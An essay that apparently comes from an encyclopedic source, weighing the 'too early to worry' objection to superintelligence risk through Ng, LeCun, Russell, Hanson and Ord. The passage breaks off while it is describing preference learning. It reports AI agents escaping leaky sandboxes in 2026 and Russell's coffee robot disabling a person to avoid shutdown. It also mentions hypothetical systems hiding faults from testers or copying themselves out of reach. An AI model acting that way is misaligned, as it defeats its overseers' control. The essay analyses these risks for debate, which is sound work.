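# The "overpopulation on Mars" objection to worrying about superintelligence

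## What Andrew Ng said and what the comparison claims

The "overpopulation on Mars" objection is an argument against working now on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. It is named after a remark by Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, who said in February 2015 that he did not work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark became the best-known form of the view that it is too early to worry about such machines.

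Ng was responding to a debate that had reached the newspapers only months earlier. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if people built a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Human-level AI, a lower bar, can do most human work at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete.

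Ng built AI systems for a living. He had taught AI at Stanford, led the deep-learning project Google Brain and co-founded the online education company Coursera. In May 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired him to run its research. According to MIT Technology Review, Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new Silicon Valley laboratory and a development office beside it, and Ng hoped to have 70 researchers and engineers in the laboratory by the end of 2015.

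### The remark and its later versions

Ng first made the argument without mentioning Mars. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, Garling (2015) asked him at the start of February whether AI was a threat. Ng replied that intelligence and sentience are very different, and that software could gain intelligence without being about to become sentient. He called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction" from what AI would do to jobs.

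Ng made the Mars comparison a few weeks later, in an interview with the news site Fusion that is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The robotics site Robohub (2015) listed the piece on 27 February, and no earlier version of the comparison is known. When the interviewer asked about Musk's and Hawking's warnings, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". He said computers were becoming more intelligent in the way that a search engine or a speech recogniser is intelligent, and that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on its way to consciousness.

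Ng gave no date when addressing whether continued progress would produce sentient AI in 40 years. He said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and cited machine translation as evidence. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way than these systems do.

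He brought up Mars only after this. He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He did not know which, and it was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively.

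Ng kept making the point for at least two years. In March 2015 he gave a keynote at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference. The abstract that insideHPC (2015) printed mentions "evil killer robots" among the hype he would separate from reality. His plainest wording comes from that spring, in Garling's *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015), where he said that nobody had set foot on Mars, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

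In September he gave Fortune (2015) a technical reason. Nearly everything that worked in AI at the time was supervised learning, in which a program studies labelled examples until it can map an input to an output, such as an email to the label "spam". Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning". People also learn by looking at unlabelled data and discovering things about the world, and he said computers were nowhere near a human brain at doing this. Language models trained on unlabelled text have since made that judgement out of date.

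That December he took part in a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that he spoke of overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. She also reports that Ng said long-term safety research was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it, a concession that people who quote the comparison usually leave out. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that in March 2016 he similarly told a San Francisco audience that he had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. A year later he was still using the Mars comparison, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports that he again linked it to sentience, which he thought might take hundreds or thousands of years.

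### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison is persuasive partly because it merges several claims. One, the timing claim, is that superintelligence is too far off to need attention now, as in Ng's "hundreds of years". The tractability claim is that nobody can do useful safety work before the dangerous machines, or their designs, exist. Ng raised this with his question about worrying productively. The attention claim is that concern about superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes. Ng put this most sharply in a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, where he wrote that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

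Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose superintelligence is two centuries away, but mathematicians could already prove useful results about how to give a machine goals it will keep to. The timing claim would be true and the tractability claim false, so the work would be possible but not urgent. Now suppose superintelligence is ten years away and nobody can do anything useful until the final design exists. Ng would still be right that work today is unproductive, but that would not be reassuring, because the builders would have to solve the whole problem between finishing the design and switching the machine on.

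The attention claim is independent of both. Even if superintelligence were close and research on its safety useful, legislators could spend so many hearings on extinction that they neglected the truck drivers whose jobs Ng worried about. If superintelligence were far off and the research futile, truck drivers would still be no worse off if the few people doing that research would never have worked on employment policy.

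Ng sounded more confident about timing than his arguments justified. In the spring interview he said evil AI was hundreds of years away, but also that he did not know what would happen in five years. At NIPS he argued that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, could not see five years ahead, so longer forecasts were useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out general AI in 20. Uncertainty about dates undermines a confident forecast of "hundreds of years" as much as a confident forecast of doom by 2035.

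The choice of Mars is also part of the argument. A commenter in an early LessWrong forum discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), noticed that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on because several other events must happen first. People would have to land on Mars, settle there and have many children, and everybody on Earth could watch this happen. If the warning signs from AI will be as slow and public, waiting is sensible. Ng did not argue that they will be, and Stuart Russell's reply focuses on how the two cases differ.

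In his 2015 remark, Ng granted that an overcrowded Mars would be "a pressing issue" and that there might eventually be AI that turned evil. On that reading, he may have disagreed with Bostrom only about when to start worrying. But in the same interview he said that he saw no path to such a machine at all, which is a stronger position and became his main one in later years.

The other feature is sentience. "Turning evil" suggests a machine that becomes conscious and comes to hate people, and Ng repeatedly gave the lack of any route to consciousness as a reason not to worry. Bostrom's argument requires a system that is very good at reaching goals and a goal that people have specified badly, but it doesn't require consciousness. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable machine could come into conflict with people without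 feeling anything, much as a chess program wins without disliking its opponent. Ng's remarks about translation and supervised learning do bear on Bostrom's case, because they concern what machines can do, but his remarks about sentience don't.

### From "too early" to "science fiction"

By 2023 Ng was making a different argument. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), he told senators that he had spoken with many of the leading people who worried about extinction, and said, "I just don't get it". He saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He then gave an example of how to estimate the risk over the next 100 years by listing the steps a catastrophe would need, guessing the chance of each and multiplying them.

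The example has three steps. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000). The other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it (less than 1 in 100). The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). The product is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Press reports have presented a calculation by Andrew Ng as a forecast. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he gives AI about a one-in-10-million chance of wiping out humanity within 100 years. Ng called the calculation "hypothetical", said that it rested on "debatable assumptions" and offered it to illustrate a method. It covers only an AI takeover and leaves out other scenarios that he discussed separately, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon. It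 is fair to quote his stated belief that the risk of a takeover is "vanishingly small", but not to present the number as his considered estimate.

Ng's figure is also very sensitive to the estimates behind it. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Once one leading system has gone wrong, the others may well have too, since companies train them in similar ways, so 1 in 100 looks low. Putting every step at 1 in 10 gives 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's figure.

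Ng's main argument for the first step was that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But a system can know what people want and still not do it. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. Those incidents came nowhere near causing extinction, but they weaken the assumption that AI systems will behave well by default.

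Ng illustrates that step with a story in which people ask an AI to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that the best method is to get rid of humans. The AI doesn't need to be sentient for this to happen, and it is the kind of failure Bostrom described. By 2023 Ng was disputing how likely such a failure was, rather than when it might happen, as he had in 2015.

He had also given up some of the tractability claim. The statement asks the government to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, to write out catastrophic scenarios and estimate how likely each one is, which is already a kind of productive work on the problem. He kept the attention claim and extended it. He said that talk of extinction was putting students off careers in AI, and that speculative worries might use up the "limited bandwidth" of Congress and the White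 House, leaving less for AI products that were actually risky.

Ng's view of the timing has also changed, though his statements from 2015 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. His 2015 figure of "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil, and he had declined to give a date for human-level AI. In March 2026 he described artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, as decades away, according to the headline of Qoshe's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). A problem decades away could arrive within the lifetime of people now at school, so it no longer looks much like overpopulation on Mars.

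In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk were "much more science fiction than science". Nine days earlier Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted by Fortune, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Constantin reports that Ng also accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as he believed it had done earlier in the boom. Ng had made a similar accusation in 2023, when he told senators that large companies wanted licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and that non-profits and individual speakers also profited from alarm.

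When Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, he was arguing that it was too early. In 2023 he made a different argument, that the probability of an AI takeover is negligible. Anyone who says it is too early accepts that the work must start at some point, and can fairly be asked when. But if the chance of a takeover really is one in ten million, the work will be as pointless on the eve of superintelligence as it was in 2015, and progress in AI capability will not by itself change that. Showing that superintelligence is near therefore answers Ng's 2015 argument but not his 2023 one.

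The charge that companies stoke fear is about their motives. A company can exaggerate a real danger or use it to keep competitors out, so the charge doesn't show how large the danger is. It does give a reason to discount what companies say about the power of their own products. It has less force against Bostrom and Hawking, who had no AI models to sell. It also fits the latest wave of warnings poorly, since Constantin says her outlet's reporting found that the people posting were imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign. Ng has a financial interest too, because he leads AI Fund, a venture firm that builds AI companies, and strict rules on AI development would cost firms like it money.

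## The case for waiting: Yann LeCun and other practitioners

Ng said he did not know how to work productively on evil AI, but he never explained in detail why nobody else could. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, has offered an explanation. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He directed AI research at Facebook (later Meta) and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded. LeCun argues that engineers make a machine safe as they build it, so safety engineers have nothing to work on until somebody has a design for a superintelligence.

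### Jet engines and blueprints

LeCun has never denied that such machines are possible. In February 2014, some months before Bostrom's book appeared, he told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence. He expected this to be harder than it looked. He said each new technique makes researchers feel they are on an open highway, when they are driving through thick fog in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. Answering questions on Reddit the same year, he said that AI would arrive gradually and leave time to think about its dangers, which he thought people should take very seriously.

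By 2016 LeCun was more dismissive. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reprints a Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk "another few decades in the future". He compared a robot that could take over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, and said engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes at once to build one. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* covered a Quora session in which he said a catastrophe was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

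In 2023 LeCun based his argument on aircraft. TechSpot quotes him telling the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and flown a thousand people across the ocean without testing it first, and that nobody would do that with a superintelligence either. He called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that people had not begun to solve because "we don't even have a good design". Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reprints a written version set in 1925, in which he says that safe long-haul flight required decades of careful engineering and refinement, not a "magical recipe for safety".

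The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how strong this argument can be. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside until it cracked, and traced the failure to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Airliners in 1925 had no pressurised cabins, so an engineer then could have worried about passenger safety for years without finding the fault.

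LeCun's argument changes with the date he chooses. The 1925 and 1930 versions support the tractability claim, because nobody then had a jet to make safe. By 1960 airlines were flying jets, so the 1960 version is a prediction that people will test a superintelligence thoroughly before they rely on it. They might not, even if he is right that safety work has to wait for a design.

LeCun's argument also depends on nobody having the design yet. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, but that this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If he is right, people who study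 the safety of language models are a little like people who studied propellers to make jets safe. But if the first superintelligence descends from those models, these researchers are already studying an early version of its design. LeCun has a stake in the answer, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative.

LeCun's own proposals fit awkwardly with the tractability claim. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such systems safe, and that the way to do it was to hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce output that violated those objectives. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a later session in which he again said that engineers could make AI safe by design. This is safety research done before the blueprint exists. LeCun could fairly reply that he can't test the idea until someone builds the machine. That is a reason to expect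 early work to be incomplete, but he evidently doesn't think it useless.

### Repairing faults as they appear

In September 2019 LeCun defended this view in a public exchange on Facebook with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, its best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that cars without brakes would kill people, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He said engineers would similarly add a term to the robot's objective to stop it from disabling the person, and would keep a way to add more terms when unforeseen faults appeared.

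Both men then used Facebook as evidence. The company had once chosen what to show people by how much they clicked, and later by how long they stayed in the app. LeCun said that it had dropped both measures and that correcting bad side effects in this way was unremarkable. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, the mistake LeCun thought only stupid engineers would make. He also brought up fossil-fuel companies, which he said had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and had campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. This example is harder for LeCun to answer, because people noticed the fault and knew roughly how to fix it, but it wasn't fixed because powerful organisations were profiting from it.

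LeCun suggested that everyone agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. He thought they disagreed about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Russell's coffee robot illustrates how this could happen, because a robot with a reason to stop people switching it off has the same reason to stop them changing its goal. Bengio wrote that as systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting a badly chosen objective and each mistake does more damage, which may leave little time or warning to react.

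TIME's editors raised the same problem in a note beneath LeCun's jet argument, pointing out that the trial and error behind modern air safety had killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could survive those failures because each crash destroyed one aircraft, investigators could study the wreckage, and airlines could ground the rest of the fleet. Repair after the fact works only when the early failures are small and somebody can undo them, but Russell warned, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal could have "an irreversible impact on humanity".

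LeCun answers that they will be small, because progress is gradual. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI improves step by step in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Earlier that year, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he gave the example of email, which brought spam and scams that people also fixed (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*).

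Gradual progress makes dangerous surprises less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that failures will be gradual. A dam can break all at once even if the water behind it rises only a little each day. A small gain in ability could likewise let a system hide a fault from its testers or copy itself beyond their reach. Speed also matters. Aviation was refined over decades, while LeCun, in his written version of the argument, allows "years" for machines to become as smart as cats and "more years" for them to match people.

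He also said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. AI researchers use those skills to build better AI. If machines are already doing original work in those fields, progress could speed up and leave less time for repairs.

### The leaky sandboxes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which gave both sides a real failure to cite. Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and similar incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that Fortune published on 1 October. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents because they were "totally preventable" and came from poor human oversight and poor system design. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, sealed-off environments for testing software,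 "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

The incidents do support part of his case. The fault appeared while the systems were still weak enough for people to stop them, and it had an ordinary cause that engineers know how to fix. Aviation safety improved through failures of this kind.

The incidents also undermine LeCun's argument about people. In 2016 and 2019 he said that a disaster would require very stupid engineers, and he thought that anyone clever enough to make a superintelligence would surely include safeguards. In 2026 he described some of the world's leading laboratories as incompetent at containment, which is one of the oldest and simplest safeguards in computing and doesn't require knowing how a superintelligence would work. The laboratories could have prepared better sandboxes but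 didn't. His remark that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" doesn't help him much either, because Russell had been warning about machines that do what people asked in a way they never wanted. On balance, the incidents are good evidence that engineers can repair early faults, but not that they will have safeguards in place before a fault appears, which is what would matter with a far more capable system.

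Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who moved from Berkeley to the French research institute Inria, interprets the same events similarly but from a different premise. LeCun thinks superhuman machines will come and that engineers will make them safe, whereas Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. According to Jordan, Hinton argues that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce that process in silicon, and can then copy the resulting system and pool what the copies learn until intelligence grows exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

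He blamed the Hugging Face incident partly on the marketing of fear but mostly on bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, whereas OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" that let its agents act without restrictions. The comparison is a little unfair, because chemical engineers do set off small explosions on purpose to measure how a gas or dust burns. But they do it inside a vessel strong enough to hold the blast, and OpenAI's mistake was running its experiments without adequate containment.

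Jordan's standard is also stricter than LeCun's. A chemical plant is supposed to have its safeguards before anyone starts the reaction, and nobody would accept decades of explosions while engineers learned to prevent them. His comparison therefore supports more safety work now on the systems that companies already run. He praised Bengio for taking action that focuses directly on safety. But he rejects speculation about a superintelligence, and he said it does real harm to young people and to technology itself when it becomes "the dominant discourse".

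### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

That complaint is a version of the attention claim. Ng made another version at Stanford in March 2017, when he said that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash a much more serious problem, job losses (Lynch 2017). He said software would compete directly with many people for work, and he thought Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study.

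Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who worry about different harms, argued in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate laboratories' reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The two best-known sceptics disagree about job loss, which Ng considers the neglected problem and LeCun considers another exaggeration. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that LeCun condemns warnings of mass unemployment too. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction.

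Ng's charge that talk of extinction is meant to hide job losses has also become harder to sustain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is one of the people LeCun accuses of frightening the public about extinction, told the same Davos meeting that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

The more general claim depends on several assumptions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. The paper questions each step. For example, the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. The paper grants that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation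 instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this distraction occurs in ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

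As intended, the extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. If the attention claim held for these readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they treat an effect as real.

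| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability of AI to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of AI to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
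| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven figures points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result shouldn't be dismissed, but there was no drop in the larger June experiment, which used the same question. Participants across the groups also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Job losses were among their main worries, which is evidence against Ng's charge as it applies to the public.

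The experiments are limited because five headlines are much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. Rating scales also don't force a choice between the two kinds of harm, since a person can give both nine out of ten. In their earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which come closer to a choice, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

Researchers do have to choose which problems to work on, and so do the legislators whose limited time worried Ng. Someone who spends a year on how to keep a future machine from resisting shutdown cannot spend that year auditing hiring software for bias. The evidence on public opinion suggests that voters are unlikely to stop pressing politicians about jobs or discrimination, but it doesn't show how foundations divide their grants, which problems ethicists take up or whom governments invite to advise them. *Anthropomorphism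 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

To settle that, someone would have to count what institutions do. *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) made a start by sorting 200 sets of AI guidelines by whether they dealt mainly with present problems such as discrimination, hypothetical ones such as superintelligence, or both. A similar count of grants, hearings and research posts, repeated over several years, could show whether growth in one kind of work had reduced the other, though it would have to allow for work that serves both. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, but argues that researchers can reduce even that risk by solving pressing present problems. A sandbox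 that doesn't leak would have protected Hugging Face in July 2026, and the people who build one are also working on containing more capable machines.

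## The case for starting early: Stuart Russell's replies

Stuart Russell replied to Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, three years after he and Allan Dafoe had answered Oren Etzioni's survey. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract that IEEE Spectrum published that October, argues that the right time to start worrying about a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long people will need to prepare for it.

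Russell used the example of a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. The lead time is the time from the start of serious work to a finished solution. A danger 50 years away is already urgent if the lead time is 50 years, but it can wait if the lead time is five. Ng gave a rough date for evil AI but no lead time, so the timing claim is incomplete. Still, if he was right about "hundreds of years", the work would be urgent now only if the lead time were also centuries long.

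Russell expected superintelligence sooner than Ng did, but still put it about 80 years away, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, his review of the book on Overcoming Bias. Russell thought people had "some breathing space" because several major breakthroughs were still missing. He was less relaxed by December 2023, when he told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought human-level AI was much closer than before. He said it was far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

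Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false. It appeals to the intuition that nobody is likely to try to move billions of people to Mars, but people were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. His Senate statement cites an estimate by Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to build human-level AI. According to Russell, that was about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same months. He suggested a different comparison, in which people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what they will breathe, drink or eat there.

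Russell's version of the analogy corrects Ng's on one point, since the danger Russell has in mind comes from the thing companies are trying to build. But people planning a Mars expedition know what the crew will need. An astronaut uses a little under a kilogram of oxygen a day, and engineers have kept crews alive in orbit for decades. Nobody has a comparable list for superintelligence, so the analogy doesn't resolve Ng's doubt about whether early work can be productive.

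*Human Compatible* also retells an episode from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times. On a walk soon afterwards he realised that if an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, the reaction could sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

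Rutherford's case shows that a leading expert can be sure something is out of reach when somebody else is about to have the key idea, but it doesn't show how often this happens. People remember Rutherford because his timing was so bad, and they forget the sceptics who were right. Physicists have also been too optimistic. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades, but no fusion plant supplies a power grid yet. Russell himself expected superintelligence to need several breakthroughs, so Rutherford's story illustrates a sudden arrival that Russell thought possible but unlikely.

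### What ten years' delay would cost

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but some invented probabilities can show the effect of delay. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving by year 20, 25% by year 30 and 50% by year 50, and preparing for it takes 20 years. People who start now finish in year 20, which leaves a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives before they are ready. If they start in year 10, they finish in year 30, and the chance rises to 25%. Waiting ten years adds 15 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, even though superintelligence is as likely as not to be more than 50 years away.

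That calculation treats a year of work now as equal to a year of work later, which Ng's remark about productive work in effect denies. Suppose each year of work in the first ten years is worth only a fraction *f* of a later year. Those ten years then count as 10*f* years, leaving 20 − 10*f* years of work at year 10, so the solution is ready in year 30 − 10*f*. If the cumulative chance of arrival rises evenly between years 20 and 30, the chance of being unready is 25 − 15*f* per cent.

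| Value of early work (*f*) | Year the solution is ready | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 23.5% |
| 0 | 30 | 25% |

If *f* is zero, people who start now are no better off than people who wait ten years, and Ng's objection succeeds. If *f* is low, it nearly succeeds. In a July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. If *f* is exactly a tenth, ten years of work reduce the chance of being unready by 1.5 percentage points. If being unready could mean extinction, that reduction is worth the salaries of a few dozen researchers, but it is a weak reason to rebuild a whole industry.

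A short lead time would also support Ng's argument. If five years of preparation were enough, people who waited until year 10 to start would be ready by year 15, before the chance of arrival had reached 10%.

### Hanson's objection

How much early work has to achieve depends on what Russell was asking for. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander repeats a remark of his that Russell had quoted with approval. He says sceptics and believers agree that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary parts of the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Hanson replied that Russell's real request was enormous. Russell wanted AI researchers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, as a satnav minimises travel time, and instead build machines that infer what everyone wants from human behaviour. Hanson thought Russell had not come close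 to justifying this change.

Hanson also rejected the asteroid comparison. Astronomers who find an asteroid can calculate its path and know what a solution must do. Hanson wrote that the warning about AI is more like hearing that a "thing" will "interact" with people at some future time. Advanced AI might turn out to be many small services, none with a very global reach, and then a solution for a single all-powerful machine would be useless. He compared preparing for it now to preparing for nuclear weapons in 1500. Much as LeCun does, he argued that people have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working on how it might fail. He advised people to collect general resources and wait until they know more.

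Hanson is right that the asteroid analogy makes the problem look much better defined than it is. But he expects people to know a lot more about the "thing" a decade before it arrives. A decade's warning is enough if the lead time is ten years or less. In the invented example, it would come ten years too late. Neither Hanson nor Russell estimates the lead time, although their disagreement depends on it.

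The year 1500 is also a convenient choice, because nobody then knew that atoms had nuclei, so nobody could have done anything useful. In 1934 physicists still had no bomb design and didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, but Szilard found useful work to do. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their uranium results. He only partly succeeded, because a French group published anyway. AI researchers in 2019 already had learning machines to experiment on, so their position was closer to Szilard's than to anyone's in 1500.

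### What is worth doing early

Ord took existential risk seriously, but in an essay written seven months before Ng's remark, he agreed with much of what Ng would say about research. He used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of choosing the right work early, when waiting would allow a better choice. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another danger mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more good.

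Nearsightedness is much less of a problem for other kinds of work. Ord thought that people heading in the wrong direction should change course as early as possible, and that a researcher who trains early has more years to use the training. Recruitment gains the most from an early start, because recruits can recruit others. He thought an extra hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, influence and trained people remain useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and are roughly the general resources Hanson wanted people to collect.

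Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and postponing most research on specific risks. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible, or that would make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. This plan is consistent with Ng's doubts about the research itself, but it contradicts the tractability claim because it still involves starting at once.

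He was least sure about what he called serial depth, which matters a great deal for the lead-time argument. However many builders there are, they can't start on the tenth storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth. If safety research is like that, a government that waits can't catch up by hiring thousands of people at the end, but it can if researchers can do most of the work side by side. Ord noted that examples from business suggest delays of a couple of years at most, far less than the 20 years in the invented example.

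### The record of early safety research

AI researchers have now done early safety work for long enough to test the tractability claim against the results. The best evidence against the claim is a method for teaching machines what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train machines on tasks whose goal nobody could easily write down as a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The paper mentions Bostrom's and Russell's concerns about machines with the wrong objectives as a problem the work might help solve.

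Their system showed a person two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better one. A neural network learned to give each clip a score, *R*, that would predict these choices:

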